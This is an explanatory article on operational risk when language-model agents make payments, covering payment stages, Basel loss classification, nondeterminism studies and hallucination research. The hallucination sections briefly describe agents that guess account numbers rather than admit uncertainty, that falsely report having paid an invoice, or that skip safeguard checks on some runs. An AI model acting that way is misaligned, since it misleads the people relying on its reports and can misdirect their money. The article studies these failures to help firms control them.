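# Operational risk from nondeterministic AI agents in financial transactions

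## Language-model agents, payments and operational risk

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal. Once a firm connects an agent to its payment software, the agent can pay a supplier, refund a customer or buy shares without anyone entering the order. It can also make mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier. Banks and their supervisors classify such mistakes under operational risk, a category that long predates AI agents and also covers clerks' typing errors and computer crashes.

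### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its output one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers over an enormous quantity of text until it predicts the next token well, then train it further to follow instructions. When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for each token that could follow the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The model produces an amount of money the same way, a few digits at a time, and nothing in the calculation itself checks that amount against a ledger.

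An LLM alone only produces text, so it can output "I have paid the invoice" without any money having moved. To make an agent, a developer connects the LLM to software tools, such as a mailbox, an accounting database or a bank's payment interface, and provides a description of what each tool does and what inputs it requires. In each round of a loop, the model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model runs any tool call and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

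Suppose an employee tells an agent to pay a stationery supplier's latest invoice. The agent opens the invoice and then writes something like this:

```
make_payment
  payee:     Lindner Papier GmbH, account ending 7745
  amount:    400.00
  currency:  EUR
  date:      15 October 2026
```

Those four fields are the bank's only record of what the employee wanted. The payment software can check that the amount is a number and that the date exists, and many account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors. But a payment of 4,000.00 instead of 400.00 would pass these checks, as would a payment to an account that the supplier has closed. An agent can therefore submit a wrong payment without causing a crash or an error message. Such errors arise earlier, when the model produces the values.

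### The path of a payment

The request's next steps depend on the country and the payment system, but an ordinary bank transfer goes through instruction, authorisation, clearing and settlement.

At the instruction stage, the payment is only a record in the company's own software, so the company can stop it however it likes. For example, the software can refuse amounts above a limit or hold the payment until a person confirms it.

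Next, the company's bank decides whether to authorise the payment. It checks that the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it and that the account holds enough money, and it usually screens for fraud and sanctions as well. However, the bank mainly checks authority, which an agent using the company's own credentials has, so a mistaken payment to an ordinary-looking supplier will tend to pass as easily as a correct one. If the payment is scheduled for a future date, as in the example, the company can normally still cancel it until shortly before the bank carries it out.

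In clearing, the company's bank and the supplier's bank exchange the payment details and work out what one owes the other. Many systems do this in batches and offset payments in both directions, so that only the difference has to move. A bank can sometimes remove a payment from a batch that has not yet settled, but someone has to notice the mistake within hours and get the bank to act.

Settlement is the transfer of money between the banks, often across accounts that both hold at a central bank. The payment system's rules set a point of settlement finality, after which neither the payer nor the system can undo the payment. This is one reason payment errors can be so costly. The company can still ask for its money back, but getting it then depends largely on the recipient.

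Instant payments leave less time to catch a mistake. The whole sequence takes seconds, so the company's best chance is before it sends the instruction. With card payments, the card issuer authorises the purchase immediately, clearing and settlement follow later, and the card schemes have a procedure for disputing a charge.

### What counts as operational risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* gives the usual definition of operational risk as the risk of a loss "resulting from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The Committee is the international body in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, and RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, which a bank uses to work out how much capital it must hold. The definition includes legal risk, such as exposure to fines and settlements,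 but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It therefore covers the legal costs if a payment error leads to a lawsuit, but not the damage if the error embarrasses the firm and customers leave.

This definition classifies losses by cause and applies whether a person or a program made the mistake. The standard's list of loss events has a category for failed transaction processing, called "execution, delivery and process management", whose examples include miscommunication, data entry errors and the misoperation of a model or system. Entry of a wrong account number by an agent clearly fits this category. Deliberate attacks on an agent by outsiders belong under external fraud in the same list.

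The Committee's accounting rules also suit payments fairly well. They distinguish the gross loss from the net loss that remains after recoveries, and list the return of a misdirected transfer as an example of a recovery. A bank may subtract the money only once it has arrived, not when its return is promised. The rules also group losses with a common root cause into a single event, so if one fault in an agent sends a month of invoice payments to the wrong account, the bank records one loss event.

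A manufacturer that pays its suppliers can also use the Basel Committee's definition of operational risk. The Committee writes for banks, and the manufacturer has no Basel capital requirement, but its payments go wrong for the same reasons.

Operational risk is distinct from market risk and credit risk, and a firm that misclassifies a loss will look for the remedy in the wrong place. Market risk is the risk of loss from price movements. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower or trading partner fails to pay what it owes. Two cases involving an agent that trades shares show how operational risk differs from market risk.

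In the first case, a firm tells the agent to buy shares in a particular company. The agent buys the right quantity at the market price, and a week later the price has dropped. This is a market loss, because every step of the process worked as it should. One can criticise the decision to buy, but the firm made that decision, not the agent.

In the second case the agent buys shares in a different company with a similar name, and their price goes up. The process failed, but the firm made money. On a strict reading of the definition, this is not operational risk because there is no loss. The Committee's rules on loss data would also leave it out, since they include an event only if its net loss reaches 20,000 euros, or a threshold of up to 100,000 euros for larger banks if the national supervisor chooses. Guidelines for supervisors on the website of Better Regulation, a regulatory information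 service, are broader. They list a gain among the ways in which operational risk may materialise, along with economic losses, near misses and lost future earnings.

The wider view, which counts mistakes even when they lose no money, is better for judging an agent. The agent would have confused the two names whether the price later rose or fell, so the price movement doesn't show how often it will do so again. A firm that counts only the mistakes that lose money will overestimate its agent's accuracy. The same is true if it leaves out near misses, such as a wrong payment that someone cancels before the bank carries it out.

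If the wrong share had fallen instead, the loss would have been operational, even though a price movement would have determined its size. *Operational risk events related to financial transactions*, an article of banking regulation in the UK's published legislation, requires supervisors to confirm that banks classify errors in entering or executing orders, and errors in the amount or maturity of a deal, as operational. The article applied to a method of calculating capital from banks' own internal models, which the Basel standard no longer allows. The standard that replaced that method also treats operational losses related to market risk as operational.

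Losses related to credit risk are treated differently. An agent at a bank might misfile the document that secures a loan, leaving the bank unable to seize the collateral when the borrower defaults. This is a process failure, as in the example of the wrong share. Yet under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rules, the bank excludes the loss from its operational loss data if its credit-risk calculation already includes it, presumably to avoid counting it twice. As a result, a bank's operational loss figures can understate how often its processes fail.

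The two share purchases do not cover every case. If the firm asks the agent for "a safe utility share" and the share it chooses then loses value, whether a process failed depends on what the instruction allowed, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

Model risk is harder to separate from operational risk because the two overlap. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US federal bank regulators, describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. A "model" in this sense is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default. A payment agent fits this definition poorly because its output is an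 action. In any case, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management.

An agent's mistakes remain part of operational risk despite that exclusion. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), let a bank flag model risk as all or part of an operational exposure. European rules are similar. *EC adopts delegated regulation on RTS on operational risk requirements under CRR*, a notice by the law firm A&O Shearman on new technical standards for EU banks, says that institutions must assign each loss event to a category and then attach any attributes that apply, including model risk. A bank can thus classify an agent's wrong payment as an execution error and also attribute it to model risk.

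### One agent, two jobs

In a hypothetical company, the accounts-payable department, which checks and pays suppliers' bills, uses an LLM-based agent. The agent has access to the mailbox suppliers write to and does two jobs there.

The agent's first job is to summarise the correspondence for a clerk. Every morning it reads the new messages and reports which suppliers have sent invoices and for how much, who disputes a delivery, and who is complaining about a late payment. Its second job is to pay the invoices. It reads each invoice, looks for the matching order in the accounting system, fills in the payee, amount, currency and date, and sends the payment request.

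Even if an agent misreads invoice amounts equally often when summarising invoices and when paying them, the consequences differ. An error in a summary reaches a clerk who has the original invoice, may spot the mistake and can correct it in a minute. When the agent makes a payment, the wrong amount goes into a valid request, and the bank sends the money because the company has authorised it.

Why would most people accept the agent for the first job but hesitate over the second, when its error rate is the same in both?

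An agent that only summarizes invoices can still cause financial losses. A clerk who has come to trust the summaries may pay an invoice without opening the original, and an error in the summary then costs as much as an error in the payment. Conversely, some payment errors cost little. If an agent overpays a supplier the company deals with every week, the supplier may simply credit the difference on the next bill.

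Under the Federal Reserve's guidance on conventional models, a model's importance depends on how much of the business its output affects and what the bank uses it for, and even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The guidance does not extend this reasoning to agents, but it also applies to the accounts-payable department. To decide which of the two jobs to give the agent, the company needs to know how often the agent is wrong, what a wrong payment costs after the company recovers what it can, and how many wrong payments the agent could make before anyone looked.

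## Nondeterminism: why the same instruction can lead to different actions

Suppose a company tests its accounts-payable agent by giving it the same invoice twice, with the same instruction and accounting records. The agent pays the invoice on one run, but on the other it holds the invoice and asks a clerk to check it. The agent is nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs or actions on different runs. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, warns that nondeterminism can lead to varying risk assessments and unreliable compliance checks.

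### Variation and error

An agent can be consistently wrong. Many European invoices write one thousand two hundred and fifty euros as "1.250,00", and an agent that reads the full stop as a decimal point will pay 1.25 euros every time. Variation can also be harmless. If an agent sometimes looks up the purchase order before the supplier's details and sometimes after, the company loses nothing as long as the agent always pays the right amount to the right account.

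Still, nondeterminism makes errors harder to find. The agent that misreads "1.250,00" will fail the first test that includes such an invoice. But if an error appears in 8 runs out of 1,000 and the runs are independent, a company that tests the same invoice 100 times has a 45% chance of never seeing the error (0.992^100 ≈ 0.45). FINOS adds that developers may not be able to tell whether a change in test results comes from their own modifications or from the model's natural variation.

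### Sampling and temperature

The most familiar source of nondeterminism is deliberate. When the software around an LLM picks the next token, it usually does so at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the likelier tokens. The model gives each token *i* a raw score z_i, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities:

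```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T))
```

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. The odds are 9 to 1, and a temperature of T raises them to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 they become 81 to 1, so the less likely token still comes up about once in 82 picks. At 0.2 they are 59,049 to 1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

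An agent makes many choices in a single task. If 20 of them each have an independent 99% chance of going the usual way, all 20 will do so in only about 82% of runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much this variation affects an agent's actions. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, the default for most providers. The tasks used simulated calendars, mailboxes and product lists that always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for entering the same values into them.

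Variation in the values, which had the lower score, had no detectable link to failure in these tests. Much of it was like writing "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Variation in the choice of tools was linked to failure. The agents completed 90% of runs correctly where the tool sequences were most stable, against 61% where they were least stable. The finding about values probably does not carry over to payments, because the values in a payment request are the payee and the amount, and an account number with one digit changed is a different account.

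### Rounding and near-ties

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random pick, so one might expect identical outputs. In practice they still vary, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  ->  1000 + 4  ->  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  ->  1000 + 8  ->  1010
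```

In the upper line, 1004 rounds to 1000 both times, so the two fours are lost. In the lower line, the fours are added together first, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Chips work in binary, but many LLMs run in a format called bfloat16, which has only two or three decimal digits of precision. The model adds up very long lists of such numbers to compute each token's score. This rounding doesn't affect the ledger, because the payment software still adds euros correctly.

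The rounding usually makes no difference because one token is far more likely than the rest, but it can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two greedy runs on the same question and shows where they diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the rest of the output depended on that word.

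An LLM writes a tool call token by token as well, so the same thing can presumably happen there, although Yuan and colleagues looked only at text. Suppose an invoice is for 400 euros and the matching order is for 395. The agent could reasonably pay or ask a clerk, and the model rates the opening tokens of the two tool names almost equally:

```
                    one run     another run
make_payment        46.65%      46.64%
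hold_for_clerk      46.64%      46.65%
```

These figures are invented, but they show how a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can decide whether the agent makes a payment. After that choice, the runs have little in common, since one contains a payment confirmation and the other a message to a clerk.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy by running four models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always with greedy decoding. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation on that test disappeared when they switched to FP32, a more precise number format. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer varied more than the others, because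 a small early difference has more text in which to grow. An agent working through a complicated invoice may well use such a model.

### Server load

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result, so rounding can make two runs of the same request differ only if the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute this change to the chip's parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes this. The same large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result each time, even though the chip does much of the work in parallel.

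The lab attributes the variation to the number of other users. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor on the chip can handle a whole sum by itself, but in a small one this would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum among several of them and combine the parts afterwards. The additions then happen in a different order and round differently. The server would give the same results for exactly the same set of requests, but a customer cannot control who else is using it. An agent might therefore pay an invoice when the server is busy and hold an identical one when it is quiet.

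To show the size of the effect, the lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this divergence is harmless in itself, but it shows that an outcome that occurs more than 99% of the time is still not guaranteed.

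The lab then rewrote the relevant calculations so that each sum always runs in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the change slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, neither of which the lab had heavily optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running LLMs on servers, soon built on this work.

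A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation if it accepts slower responses, but one that uses a model through a provider's interface depends on the provider to remove it. The guarantee holds only for a given chip and software version, so upgrading either can still change the answers.

### Changes to the model and the data

A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, or alter the software that runs it, without telling customers, so the same instruction then goes to a different system. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two commercial models whose providers returned the expected model names, but could not verify which version of the model's parameters had handled each request. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites Anthropic's September 2025 report of a related fault, in which an error in its sampling software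 caused random anomalies in its Claude models at particular batch sizes.

The results of tool calls can change too. An instruction to pay "the latest invoice" refers to a different document once another invoice arrives, and money that was in an account at nine o'clock may be gone by ten. The model then receives different input, so a different action does not show that the model is nondeterministic, although the employee who typed the instruction will see only that the same words led to two different payments.

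When circumstances have changed, the company often wants the same instruction to lead to a different action. If an employee repeats a payment instruction after the payment has gone through, the agent should check the accounting records and decline, so that it doesn't pay the supplier twice.

### Output drift in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco, two IBM researchers, tested five models on three kinds of financial work: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, which made 480 runs, and counted how many outputs were identical character for character. At temperature zero the results were:

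| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The data cannot support Khatchadourian and Franco's broad conclusion that small models suit regulated work and large ones do not. They base it on the view that nondeterminism at the largest scale results from the model's design. A rate of 12.5% means 2 outputs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. For the small models, even 16 identical outputs out of 16 are consistent with a true rate as low as about 81%. On database queries, the 120-billion-parameter model produced more identical outputs, 31%, when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.2. Added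 randomness should not make outputs more consistent, so the increase is probably noise.

Only one model in the study had more than 100 billion parameters, so its poor result could reflect that particular model or the way its server ran it, rather than its size. Thinking Machines Lab's test is strong evidence against size as the cause. The lab used a model with almost twice as many parameters, which gave 1,000 identical answers once the lab kept the order of the additions constant.

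The differences between tasks may matter more for payments. At temperature 0.2, four of the five models still repeated their database queries perfectly, but their answers about filings varied. A query has to follow a strict format, which leaves less room for alternative wording. A payment request has four short fields, so it is more like a query than an answer about a filing.

Identical text can also be wrong. A model that reports the same wrong revenue figure 16 times scores 100%. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they "measure repeatability, not correctness".

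### Same decision, different path

An agent takes several steps before it reaches a decision, and those steps can vary even when the decision does not. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined this in 2,957 runs on two kinds of made-up cases. In one, the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert about a suspicious transaction. In the other, it had to deal with an error in financial data, such as a negative price for a trade. The agents could call simulated tools, including a check against a sanctions list.

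With one model on one task, the agent reached the same decision on every run in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on every run in only 26%. The model ran at its provider's default temperature, not at zero, so ordinary sampling may account for much of the variation.

Such percentages depend heavily on the number of runs per case. Suppose an agent chooses "escalate" with probability 0.9 and "dismiss" with probability 0.1, independently on each run. The chance that all *k* runs agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which for the same agent is 73% with three runs and 43% with eight. Some models in the study had three runs per case and others had eight, so one cannot rank them by agreement rate. The formula also counts agreement on the wrong answer, which has probability 0.1^k if "escalate" is correct. The related measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts,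 leaves that term out.

When the software failed to extract a decision from an agent's output, it could record a default decision without marking it as one. Several unreadable outputs for one case could then look like perfect agreement.

The claims in *Replayable Financial Agents* have become more modest over time. The January 2026 abstract stated that small models were 100% deterministic and that determinism had a correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness to the evidence. A March revision reported no detectable correlation between determinism and accuracy. The current version omits the pooled correlation, along with a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent, and describes only the configurations it tested.

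*DFAH-Bench* adds newer models and more detailed records. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases from the same two tasks, again with default sampling settings. Agreement here means the share of runs that match the most common result for a case, so two matching runs out of three count as 67%.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
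|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95% | 94% |
| Tools, in order | 69% | 67% |
| Tools, in order, with the values entered and results returned | 52% | 45% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated the problem each time. But on one run it searched the history of earlier repairs with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while on the other two it found an entry describing 50 similar cases. If the history had supported a different decision, the wording of that search could have changed the outcome.

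### Does finance need determinism?

Many writers on financial AI treat determinism as a requirement. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) lists deterministic computation among four things every financial AI system must have, because it matters for trust, testing and audit. The paper requires ordinary software to do the core calculations in a financial decision, but it does not require an LLM's text to be repeatable word for word.

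Auditing is the best argument for a stricter requirement. If an auditor asks why the agent paid a certain supplier in March, the company will want to rerun the case and show that the same evidence leads to the same payment. An agent that pays on one rerun and refuses on the next makes the original payment look arbitrary. But the rerun also needs the tool results from March. Khatchadourian distinguishes a rerun with these frozen results from a live one, in which the tools may return new information.

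An auditor investigating a past transaction needs a record of what the agent did more than the ability to run it again. Companies check a clerk's old decision by looking at the invoice, the order and the approval, rather than asking the clerk to make it again. A good log of the agent's inputs, tool calls and results serves the same purpose, whether or not the model is deterministic. Supervisors also have their own rules about which records banks must keep.

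Such a log has to be complete, and agreement between runs does not prove that it is. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs, and the records still agreed perfectly. Only a comparison with a separate list of completed calls exposed every deletion.

Determinism also doesn't guarantee correct actions. An agent that always reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 would pass any test of repeatability. *DFAH-Bench* includes an observed example from a made-up reconciliation task, where the agent had to compare two financial records and escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, a small Granite model chose "investigate" instead on all three runs.

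Another experiment in *DFAH-Bench* shows that a more repeatable system can be less accurate. Khatchadourian compared two automated checks that decide whether a banking agent may go ahead with an action, using cases built from explicit rules. One check asked an LLM for a written decision, and the other used a model that chooses from fixed categories. For a typical case, 98.7% of the category model's verdicts agreed with one another, against 93.1% for the LLM. But the category model matched the correct verdict only 54.5% of the time, against 82.6% for the LLM. It gave the same wrong verdict on every attempt in 46 cases, while the LLM did so in 9. Some of these mistakes were cautious, such as blocking an action instead of sending it for review, so the figures do not measure harm.

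Repeatability also means consistency only on identical inputs, but a company rarely receives the same invoice twice. It needs similar invoices to get similar treatment. When Khatchadourian changed only the layout of the data sent to the two checks, the category model's verdicts changed more than the LLM's, by about 8 percentage points after allowing for each system's ordinary variation. Missing answers prevented the planned statistical test, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Even so, a system can give the same answer to the same input every time and still change its answer because of a formatting difference that a clerk would hardly notice.

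Determinism is also not always necessary. An agent that checks the supplier and then the order on Monday, but the order and then the supplier on Tuesday, has done the same work. *DFAH-Bench* reanalysed older runs and found 122 groups in which every run reached the same decision but the paths varied. In 17 of these groups, only the order of the tools changed. In 58, the agent used the same tools but called some of them a different number of times.

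The remaining 47 groups are more worrying, because some runs used a tool that others left out. In most of these groups, the difference involved a tool that takes an action or acts as a safeguard, not just one that gathers evidence. The records don't show whether every call was necessary, so someone who knows the task has to judge. But a payment agent that skips the check for a changed bank account on one run in ten has a problem, even if the account happened to be right each time.

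It therefore makes sense to require determinism in some parts of the agent's work but not all of it. The company can let the wording of a message to a supplier vary, but it has good reason to insist that the same evidence always produce the same payee, amount, currency and date, and that the required checks always take place. A fixed workflow helps. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, two small models had to compare records using the same four tools in every case, and they repeated every step and decision exactly in all 99 groups of runs that he could score. However, a fixed workflow also makes the agent less flexible, because it cannot add a fifth step when an unusual invoice needs one.

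## Hallucination: how a false statement becomes a wrong payment

Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives an invoice, but the page with the supplier's bank details is missing from the scan. The agent can ask a clerk for the account number or make up one that looks right. If it makes one up, it is hallucinating, which means presenting as fact something that is false or that its evidence doesn't support. The false statement can be a sentence in a message or a value in a payment request.

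### What the word covers

People use "hallucination" for several faults that have different causes. An invented fact, such as the made-up account number, has no source at all.

A stale belief is one that was true but no longer is. For example, an agent may read the company's bank balance and keep reporting it after another payment has gone out. The model's general knowledge also goes out of date, because its training data ends at some point. *FinCutBench* (2026) is a benchmark for finding that point in models' knowledge of finance.

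A wrong inference starts from true, current data. The agent might correctly read a 400-euro invoice and a 50-euro credit note from the same supplier, then add the two and pay 450 euros instead of 350.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and distinguishes intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If the invoice in the prompt is for 400 euros and the agent states 4,000, the hallucination is intrinsic. If a supplier's bank details are missing and the agent invents an account number, the hallucination is extrinsic.

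*Innovation* (2026) defines hallucination mathematically, without regard to truth. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even true ones. The definition is convenient for proofs but unsuitable for payments, where a model that correctly states the amount on this morning's invoice would count as hallucinating because that amount was not in its training data.

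*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, defines hallucination more narrowly than Kalai and colleagues do. It counts only invented information that an agent asserts as truth, including false claims about the agent's own work. It treats forgetting the existing state of a system and guessing without checking as separate errors. False claims about the agent's work can cost money even without a wrong payment. For example, if an agent reports that it has paid an invoice when it has not, the supplier may charge a late fee.

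### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling has patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if it appears often enough in the text.

Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model has to sort them. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, Kalai and colleagues show that:

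```
rate of false outputs  >=  2 x rate of sorting mistakes
```

A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of the statements, so the formula gives a rate of false outputs near 100%. This matches random guessing, which gets a birthday wrong 364 times out of 365. A related result applies to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays do, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

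Like birthdays, bank account numbers follow no pattern, apart from their check digits, and a small supplier's number may never have appeared in the training data. An agent therefore has to get the number from a document or database, and if it finds none, the only correct output is that it does not know.

Models could learn to say when they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The second stage of training is supposed to make models more truthful, but they argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure can only gain by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this grading, and the other gave only partial credit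 for admitting uncertainty.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

```
p - (1 - p) x t/(1 - t)
```

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains from answering only when it is more confident than the threshold. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. At t = 0.999 it costs 0.999/0.001 = 999 points. The expected scores for three levels of confidence are:

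| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −599.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | −9.00 |
| 99.95% | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

An agent that is 99% sure of an account number should fill it in under the t = 0.5 rule and ask a clerk under the t = 0.999 rule. The stricter rule suits jobs where one wrong payment costs as much as 999 correct ones save.

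Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and the users. A company with one agent and one kind of payment, however, can estimate what its mistakes cost. But writing the threshold into the agent's instructions works only if the model can distinguish 99% from 99.95%, and they leave open whether existing models can. In one example, they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

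Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's score on such tests, and it is plausible that this incentive leads to more hallucination. But they do not compare the hallucination rates of a model trained with the usual grading and one trained with penalties for wrong answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### How often current models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a scoring rule that matches the proposal at t = 0.5. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and total scores range from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

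Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 points. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined to answer the remaining 9%.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures above imply a rate of about 73% (24 out of 33). In the April results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third with a score of only 20 because it rarely declined. Its implied hallucination rate was about 86%. The lowest rate in the recent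 results was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B, which must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

If the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 9 points, the value for t = 0.9, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.1 would score 67 − 9 × 24 = −149. This is not a prediction, because the model might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the penalty. But the calculation does show that even the models with the best scores on this benchmark would be unsafe to use for payments if they had to work from memory.

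A payment agent shouldn't have to work from memory, however, because it has the invoice. Tests on financial documents are closer to its job, though much of this research is about detecting hallucinations rather than how often a payment agent produces them. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) builds on PHANTOM, a benchmark that pairs questions and answers with passages from four types of US company and fund filings. On PHANTOM, hallucinations became harder to detect as the passage got longer. A company that relies on an automated checker should therefore test it on its longest contracts as well as on one-page invoices.

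*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes two tests that resemble problems in accounts payable. The first checks whether a model mixes up names and figures when it summarizes financial texts in which they are deliberately similar. The second has 30 sets of five questions about regulatory and financial documents, and one question in each set has no answer in the document. An agent faces the same kind of problem when an invoice is missing bank details. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) looks for signs of hallucination in a model's internal states, which a company can do only if it has access to them. A company that wants an error rate for its own agent will probably have to measure it on its own invoices, including some with missing pages.

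### From a false value to a payment

Some hallucinated tool calls never lead to a payment. A model may call a tool that does not exist, or give a real tool an argument it does not accept. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a program that compares each call with a list of registered tools and rejects any call that does not match. Take the earlier payment to Lindner Papier, whose real account ends in 7745, and suppose that the program receives these three calls:

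```
send_money     payee: Lindner Papier GmbH, account ending 7745
               -> rejected, no such tool

make_payment   payee: Lindner Papier GmbH, account ending 7745
               priority: high
               -> rejected, no such field

make_payment   payee: Lindner Papier GmbH, account ending 3318
               amount: 400.00   currency: EUR   date: 15 October 2026
               -> accepted
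```

The program rejects the two calls with the right account and accepts the third, which has the wrong account, because only the third has the correct form. The company's bank has no reason to refuse the payment, so it sends the money. The agent reports that it has paid Lindner Papier, and the company may discover the error only when the supplier sends a reminder.

Check digits stop some invented account numbers. An IBAN, the account number format that European banks use, contains two digits calculated from the rest, and only about 1 random number in 97 passes the check. But a model usually has real account numbers in its input. If the input contains invoices from several suppliers, the model may copy the account number from the wrong invoice, and the check won't catch the error because a real account number always passes.

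A safer design keeps the model from writing the number. In *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026), the software pauses to ask the user for a card number, verifies its check digit and stores it in a variable. Later steps read the number from that variable, so the model cannot change a digit. The paper's conclusion that critical information "can never be tampered or hallucinated" is too strong, because an agent that has to choose among 200 stored suppliers can still choose the wrong one, and the software will then retrieve that supplier's number.

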